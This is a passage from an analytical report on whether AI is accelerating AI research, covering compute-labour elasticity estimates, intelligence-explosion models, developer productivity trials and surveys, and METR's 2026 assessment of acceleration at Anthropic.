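An estimate based on 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, one for each firm and year, puts the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. But this estimate ignores the growth of the models themselves. Researchers might learn a lot about GPT-2 from an experiment that would teach them little about GPT-4. A second version therefore replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the latest training run, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

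The same spending can produce both answers. Suppose wages double and the price of compute falls to a quarter, making compute eight times cheaper relative to labour. Meanwhile, the size of training runs and the laboratory's research compute per employee both grow 100-fold. Measured in raw compute, the mix changes 100-fold alongside an eightfold change in relative price, which implies an elasticity of 2.2. Measured in near-frontier experiments, the mix doesn't change, because each experiment now takes 100 times the compute. But the price of an experiment rises 12.5-fold relative to wages. Since the laboratory keeps the same mix despite that rise, it appears to have no substitute for experiments, and the elasticity is zero.

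The estimate of zero depends heavily on an assumption that fills a gap in the data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost a third as much as its training compute and applied that ratio to every firm and year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, so only changes in headcount can alter the number per employee. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio is doubtful, since the estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs implies a ratio of research to training compute of nine to one, not one to three. An error in the ratio would cancel out of the calculation if it were constant, but not if the true ratio changed over the decade.

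The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. With data from 2020 onwards only, the estimate drops to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. It drops further, to 0.89, when the price of compute is adjusted for better algorithms, which let researchers do more with each operation and so make useful compute cheaper faster than chip rental prices have fallen. Whitfill and Wu describe this result as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the value that separates a limit on progress from no limit in their model. The standard error is 0.10, so an elasticity of exactly 1 can't be ruled out.

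A forecaster could therefore choose a value from about zero to 2.6, depending mostly on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

### Do experiments have to be large?

Davidson (2025) argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that they mostly won't, because the scarce input is experiments, not compute as such. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. If better AI also doubles research labour, then both inputs double and so does research effort, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them.

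One objection is that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, and fixed compute allows only a fixed number of those. Davidson replies that the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. Methods still kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which no number of extra researchers could have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of, say, 0.7, because the number of researchers was growing quickly at the time.

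Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), list ways to do AI research with less compute. One is to extrapolate from small training runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also check experiments for bugs before running them, stop them as soon as the result was clear, and analyse each one more thoroughly. They could work on prompting and on the software that turns a model into an agent, neither of which requires much training. These savings are plausible, but predicting the performance of one known recipe is easier than choosing among hundreds of new ones.

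Sceptics often borrow an elasticity of substitution from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. Davidson calculates that this value, with equal weights on labour and compute, would limit AI software progress to about six times its present speed. The economic estimates he has heard of range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies limits of roughly 2 to 100 times the present speed.

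He considers a ceiling below ten implausible after discussing with AI researchers what they could do with unlimited skilled labour. He also doubts that factory data apply here, because those studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that raising all of their colleagues to the level of the best would speed up progress sixfold. Firms also adapt over time. A factory with twice the workers and the same machines is crowded at first, but its managers can eventually reorganise production around the extra labour.

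Davidson's best guess is an elasticity of substitution between 0.83 and 1. If labour and compute have equal weights and compute is held fixed, ten times the labour gives 2.8 to 3.2 times the research effort, and a thousand times the labour gives 10 to 32 times. He says he put the argument together quickly, and his view that certain ceilings are implausible rests on judgement rather than measurement. Still, his point about smarter workers seems right, and it weakens any argument that relies on the manufacturing figure alone.

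A reader's comment on the post raises a more basic objection, that the ceiling depends on assuming labour and compute happen to be in balance today. If only one slow researcher, Bob, worked on AI, with all of today's compute, he could apply the same formula from his own starting point. He could then conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make his work only a few times faster. That is absurd, because today's laboratories are already far faster than Bob would be.

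With an elasticity of 0.5 and the weights from the worked example, the formula also implies that unlimited compute with fixed labour would speed up research by a factor of only 1.8. Yet companies keep spending enormous sums on compute. They may have other reasons to buy it, such as training larger models and serving customers, but the comment shows that applying the CES function over many orders of magnitude is risky.

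### Can the acceleration feed itself?

A one-off improvement in tools speeds up progress for a while, but the effect fades as good ideas get harder to find. The faster pace would last only if better methods kept producing better tools. The extreme case is a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with a toy model. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after two papers the methods are efficient enough for the same chips to run two AI researchers. If the next doubling in efficiency takes four papers, the pair also need two months, and the pace of progress stays the same. If it takes three, they need only a month and a half, and progress accelerates. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows.

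The *return to research* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is λ/β in the notation of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model. A return above 1 means that software progress accelerates, provided that AI can do all the research and nothing else limits progress. Eth and Davidson cite central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for SAT solving. After allowing for gains that these figures omit, they guess a return of 1 to 4 for AI software. Because researchers had growing compute in all the years studied, Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. The size of this reduction is a judgement, and the new range is consistent with progress either accelerating or not.

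Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, make a larger cut to the return. They guess that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute. If a company spends efficiently, an input's share of spending equals its weight in the production function. With a Cobb-Douglas function and fixed compute, AI can multiply only labour, which has the remaining one-third weight, so they divide the return by three. Their figures for OpenAI give a return of about 0.96 before the cut and 0.32 after it. Estimates based on the number of published papers are above 1 before the cut, but all of their central estimates are below 1 after it.

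Dividing by three assumes that better methods don't reduce the compute that experiments need. If they do, as Davidson argues, both inputs grow and the division no longer applies. Ho and Whitfill therefore want direct experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing the improvements they find. These would be much more informative than another estimate from company budgets, although only a large laboratory could run them at the scale that matters most.

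Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a production function. In their model, better methods raise capability, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better methods. The loop accelerates without new chips or staff if

(return to research) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If any factor shrinks, for example because researchers run short of compute for experiments, the product of the factors can fall below 1 and the acceleration stops.

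They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They link efficiency to capability using Epoch AI's data, in which tripling effective compute adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

The observed figure is lower, at about 9% per point. This spreads a fourfold productivity gain over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with Anthropic's coding agent, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported the fourfold gain in a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has probably not been feeding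 itself over this period, though the loop seems to be getting stronger. Their data end in mid-2026 and exclude later laboratory evidence, whose meaning is still disputed.

Even 9% is probably too high as an average. They think the survey overstates the gain, and the gain is in people's work, which is only one input to research. With the weights from the worked example, quadrupling labour raises research effort 2.1-fold under Cobb-Douglas, or about 5% per point. With an elasticity of 0.5, the increase is about 3% per point.

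An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If AI had doubled productivity over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the total would still be fourfold, but the recent gain would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold if we ignore the conversion from labour to research effort.

The threshold depends on the disputed rate of progress in methods. The table varies only that rate and holds the other assumptions fixed, including threefold growth in research inputs.

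| Yearly gain in efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 42% |
| 2.5× | 18% |
| 3× | 15% |
| 6× | 9.4% |
| 10× | 7.3% |

A gain of 9% per point would be enough at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year. Even four times that gain would fall short at the 1.5-fold rate that Cunningham and colleagues take from the small-scale retraining experiments. The lower rate deserves some weight because the question is what happens when compute stops growing.

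Tadepalli finds the same uncertainty with a different model. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute, and concludes that a software intelligence explosion requires fast progress in both. This means the return on each must exceed 1, and his central estimates are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, ranging from 0% of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. However, his model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute used for experiments, so the 49% doesn't account for the bottleneck that worries Whitfill and Wu.

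### How much credit belongs to compute

All of these models treat research as something people or AI systems do with the help of compute. Another view is that growing compute made the better methods discoverable, because it allowed more and larger tests. Those methods would then be partly due to hardware.

Past growth in compute and labour supports this. The reader who invented Bob estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, while the labour devoted to frontier research grew by three or four. Eth and Davidson raise this possibility as an objection to their own estimates, noting that most of the software gains might have stopped without the growth in hardware. Josephson provides further support, finding that the methods most valuable at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

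Ho and Whitfill's figures allow a rough estimate of how much credit for progress could shift from methods to compute. OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, compute supplied about three-quarters of the growth in research effort. In the earlier example, where training compute grew fivefold and efficiency threefold, methods accounted for 41% of progress. If three-quarters of that 41% is also attributed to compute, compute's share of the total rises from 59% to about 90%, though much of that share would reflect larger budgets rather than better chips.

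This calculation assumes a Cobb-Douglas function and steady growth, and its result depends on the choice of weights. It also doesn't justify holding methods fixed in a forecast. If compute produces better methods, a forecast that includes growth in compute has to include those methods too. Methods would also keep improving if the number of researchers stayed constant, because the same people would keep making discoveries.

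Labour's share of the credit for past methods is small partly because the number of researchers grew slowly, and AI assistants could raise it. Even in a model that credits compute with most past methods and gives labour a weight of one-third, tools that made every OpenAI researcher ten times as productive would raise research effort about 2.2-fold. That is nearly as much as the 2.4-fold increase from a year of growth in the company's compute.

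## Trials, field studies and surveys of people who use AI tools

Economic models can estimate the effect of a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, but not how much today's assistants help. *AI uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a researcher's output. Most attempts to measure it have studied programmers, because their work leaves detailed records and AI research involves a lot of programming. The results range from a slowdown to a doubling, depending on the tools, the work and what the investigators counted.

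### Timing people with and without AI

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early controlled trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Participants had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, put the speed-up at 56% but doubt that it is a good guide to ordinary work. Few programmers spend their days on such tasks, and the model's training data probably included many similar servers.

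Their own trial, for METR, used 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, which sixteen developers brought from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Before each task, the developer estimated how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers were free not to use it, but those who did mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

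Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. They say the same tools might well speed up work on a small new project.

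The trial was small. Its raw averages show a 34% slowdown, but the tasks done with AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' advance estimates, and adjusting for that reduces the slowdown to 19%. The trial also tested tools from the first half of 2025, which are now well out of date.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

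| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up estimates suggest a speed-up, but both are also consistent with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

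Holding back even a few tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI, and AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 90% on the other three. The total falls from 40 hours to 27.8, a saving of about 30%. If the developer submits only the first seven tasks, the measured saving will be only 5%.

METR had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

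METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with better pay. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would stop people from withholding particular tasks but would discourage even more of them from joining. As the tools improve, the people who gain most from them will be the hardest to recruit for any trial that might require working without them.

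The refusals are some evidence that the tools help, though perhaps more by reducing effort than by saving time. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers in the first trial also told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort. People may keep using a tool for that reason even if it doesn't save them time.

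### Following the work from code to release

Field studies avoid this recruitment problem because they observe people who take up AI at their own pace. But people who adopt it early or use it heavily may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

In June 2025, the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Over the year to April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

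Some of that came from other changes at the company. To account for them, he and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they first used AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among other developers there whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use.

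The size of the effect is uncertain. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither of them statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods count some of AI's effect as general change over time. But high output may also partly explain heavy use, since a developer who ships more code will accumulate more AI-written code.

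People don't seem to have gamed the target that managers announced, for instance by splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. None of the checks measures how useful the additional code was.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. This difference may help explain why METR's first trial, which used mature projects, found a slowdown while other studies found gains.

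Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose about 12-fold, and some of this money pays for compute.

Reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, doubling the load on each. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, which suggests that quality didn't drop suddenly, but He and colleagues note that this measure would miss problems that build up slowly.

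AI research software shows signs of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. By the end of the period it covers, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces and typically a somewhat smaller share of those with them, although the gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor. Human review fell most clearly among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. In the full sample, humans now review fewer than 30% of these operators' pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024.

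Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to finished software. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with data on their use of AI. They paired each adopter with someone who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the adopter's own year might have been using it privately.

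The effects below are for developers who use autocomplete and two kinds of agents, one they supervise as it works and one that works alone. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

| What a developer produces | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
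| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The gain shrinks at every stage because someone still has to fit the code together, check it and decide what to ship. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

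Counting releases could understate the gain if each one now contains more improvements. The study also relies heavily on public projects and leaves out most software companies build for their own use. Even so, counting commits or lines of code would be a very poor guide to how much more software reaches users.

### How a tenfold gain becomes less than twofold

Simple arithmetic shows how a large gain in one step can shrink. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and everything else takes as long as before, then

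overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes up five hours of a ten-hour job and becomes ten times faster. The coding now takes half an hour and the rest still takes five hours, so the whole job takes 5.5 hours. That makes the job about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only twice as fast.

After this change, coding takes up 9% of the remaining time. Making it twice as fast again would raise the overall speed-up from 1.8 to 1.9, whereas doubling the speed of everything else would raise it to 3.3. A modest tool for reviewing or testing code could therefore save more time than another big improvement in writing it.

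The calculation assumes that the other steps don't get slower. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than comparable ones. If everything other than coding took 20% longer, the overall speed-up in the example would drop from 1.8 to about 1.5.

It also assumes that the person who saves time on coding can spend it on the other steps. If only a separate, already overloaded reviewer can do them, faster coding just lengthens the reviewer's queue.

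Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. With equal weights on the two, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. The estimate covers how code and human effort combine, so it can't be used directly in models that combine research labour with experiment compute. It also reflects the tools available at the time and would rise if AI took over more of the checking.

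### AI agents working alone on research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could handle two of the slow steps in AI research, choosing what to test and judging what a result means. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data has changed in ways that make a model's predictions unreliable. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and access to chips for experiments. An author of each paper then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would.

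The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Humans helped only with a bug in the agent software and some administrative matters. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was poor judgement about which ideas deserved more work. They began with hypotheses much like the original authors' but dropped the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer that they could consult never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have reconsidered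 the approach.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced much the same failures, so the result doesn't seem specific to one model or its software. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more papers with newer models, including Opus 5.

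The experiment measured how well agents can replace researchers, which is harder than helping them. A researcher who checked in each morning could have told the agents to return to an abandoned idea and still left the engineering to them. If engineering were half the work and the agents did it without taking any of the researcher's time, the researcher could finish projects twice as fast.

The result may also matter less for parts of AI development where success is easy to score, such as making a kernel faster or lowering training loss. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that beat human baselines when they had a fixed number to improve, including in the NanoGPT speedrun. How far the result should lower a forecast depends partly on how much work at the leading laboratories is like this rather than open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues don't know.

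### Asking the experts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much progress depends on hardware and other inputs. Respondents estimated how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with only half as much of one of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

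Respondents thought progress would have slowed the most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and the least if researcher effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. But they considered all five factors important, and the survey's report treats the small differences between them as evidence against the view that cheap computing dominates.

The answers are hard to interpret because the halvings aren't the same size. Suppose the price of computing fell by 99% over the decade, so that a dollar bought 100 times as much. One respondent might take "half" to mean a fall of 49.5%, after which a dollar buys only twice as much. Another might halve the pace of decline, after which it buys ten times as much. The first reading cuts compute per dollar 50-fold and the second tenfold, while halving researcher effort is only a twofold cut. Computing could therefore rank first because respondents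 imagined losing much more of it.

The inputs also overlap. Funding pays for both researchers and chips, and researchers produce the algorithms, so the answers can't be added up to give each input's share of the credit. An unexpectedly large number of respondents answered 0% or 100%, which suggests some misunderstood the question.

Earlier rounds don't resolve these problems. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reran a 2016 survey with almost identical questions. Repeating the wording makes it easier to track changes in opinion but also repeats any ambiguity. AI Impacts has found that seemingly unimportant changes in how it frames a question can change the answers.

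An older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), asked about adding compute instead of taking it away. In it, 51.2% of participants expected unlimited computing resources to at least double the rate of progress. Nearly half expected less than a doubling, which implies that they saw people or ideas as a serious limit, though they answered before most of the recent growth in training runs.

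### How much faster do people feel?

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and students, about how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked in several ways how much more *value* they produced, and the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times as much.

These answers can differ because people with AI take on different work. Suppose an engineer spends half of a 40-hour week on tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and the other half using AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The engineer has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, a threefold gain in speed. But if the charts and dashboards are worth only as much as 30 hours of the engineer's usual work, the value of the week's work has risen 1.25-fold. Epoch AI makes the same point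 about estimates based on how long AI-assisted code would have taken to write by hand. Without AI, engineers would have built less or built something else, so such estimates give an upper limit on the time saved.

METR is cautious even about the value figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could check public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

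That trial is the only study METR knows of that compared perceived and measured gains for the same people doing the same work. The developers in it thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had slowed them to 0.84 times their normal speed. In the 2026 survey, the median respondent estimated that the gain in value in March 2025, when the trial was under way, had been about 1.3-fold. The two groups did different work, so some of the survey's respondents may really have gained that much. But that estimate is suspiciously close to the speedup the trial's developers mistakenly thought they had.

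People seem to be better at comparing tasks than at judging what AI does for them. In the first trial, the correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.6, so developers had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take long but mainly misjudged the effect of AI. Expert guesses don't always favour AI. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but engineering turned out to be what the agents did well.

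Self-reported gains may be more useful for tracking trends, if people exaggerate by about the same factor each year. Respondents to METR's survey put their gain at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, an increase by a factor of about 1.5. In the first of the two trials, tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. In the second, they took 0.82 times as long among the ten returning developers, also a change by a factor of roughly 1.5. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, given the wide margins of error and the tasks that developers held back.

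The size of the gain is much less certain. If the survey's respondents overestimated the tools' effect as much as the trial's developers did, a reported twofold gain would be about 1.3-fold. With the weights on labour and compute from the earlier example, a true doubling of researchers' output would raise research effort by roughly 40–45%, and a 1.3-fold gain would raise it by about 15%. The error could be smaller now that the tools are better, but self-reports alone can't show whether it is.

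## Measurements from inside AI laboratories

AI companies have records that no outside trial has, showing how their unreleased models score, how much compute each training run used and how much their staff rely on AI. They can use these records to check whether the models are improving faster, as well as whether people are finishing tasks sooner. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their own measures, and Anthropic let METR examine many more.

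### What Anthropic reported about itself

The simplest measure is the amount of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The increase began in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and steepened in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Demirer and colleagues' finding that commits rose far more than releases suggests the same.

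Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

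Even if Claude instantly finished the 26% of the work that it leads, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, by the same arithmetic as for faster coding. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mostly leads work that nobody was waiting for.

Big jumps in capability don't always come from AI assistance. Claude Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models, and Anthropic attributed the jump to human research. Some staff had claimed that the model made major research contributions by itself. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach specified by a person. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers four explanations for the jump: a fluke or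 catching up, more training compute, better skills at working as an agent, and AI-assisted research. Only the last would mean that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

By August, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research close to twofold overall. In its public risk report that month, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. Mowshowitz notes that in the system card published with Claude Opus 5.5, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold.

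The factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the two conditions for meeting it: overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. In its early November filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

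### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence on this point, because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately. The later investigation relied much more on records.

METR assessed the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and past data on how efficiently its models learned. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too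 sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained points on it at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It believes that most of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI, and tentatively puts the share at about 80% (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

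Staff said that AI was mainly assisting researchers and that its fully autonomous contributions were still less important, though METR saw signs that this could soon change. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

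Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap.

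METR seems to have had little reason to exaggerate. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year. But the team still disagreed internally after seeing the evidence.

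McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis from Anthropic "in the coming weeks". By 24 November, Anthropic had warned that it was very close to AI that builds itself, according to a TechCrunch headline listed in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). That warning concerns what the models may soon be able to do, not how much faster they have been improving.

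### How far the estimate moves

News reports give several ranges for the acceleration, partly because METR's statistical interval differs from its overall judgement. The interval covers only uncertainty within one calculation, while the judgement also reflects doubt about whether that calculation measures the right thing.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, newest internal models included | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
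| METR's overall judgement | about 2×; 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Other laboratories' models included | 1.4× |
| Anthropic's estimate with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |

The newest internal models account for the difference between 1.7 and 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, called Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. They matter more than the small change in the estimate suggests because, as Mowshowitz concedes, someone using only public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate.

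A one-time jump can easily look like acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises ten points a year, and one unusually good model adds another nine. That year's gain is 1.9 times the usual one, even if growth then returns to ten points a year. If later models keep scoring above the old trend, that is evidence of a faster rate, although three models from a few months can't show how long the faster rate will last.

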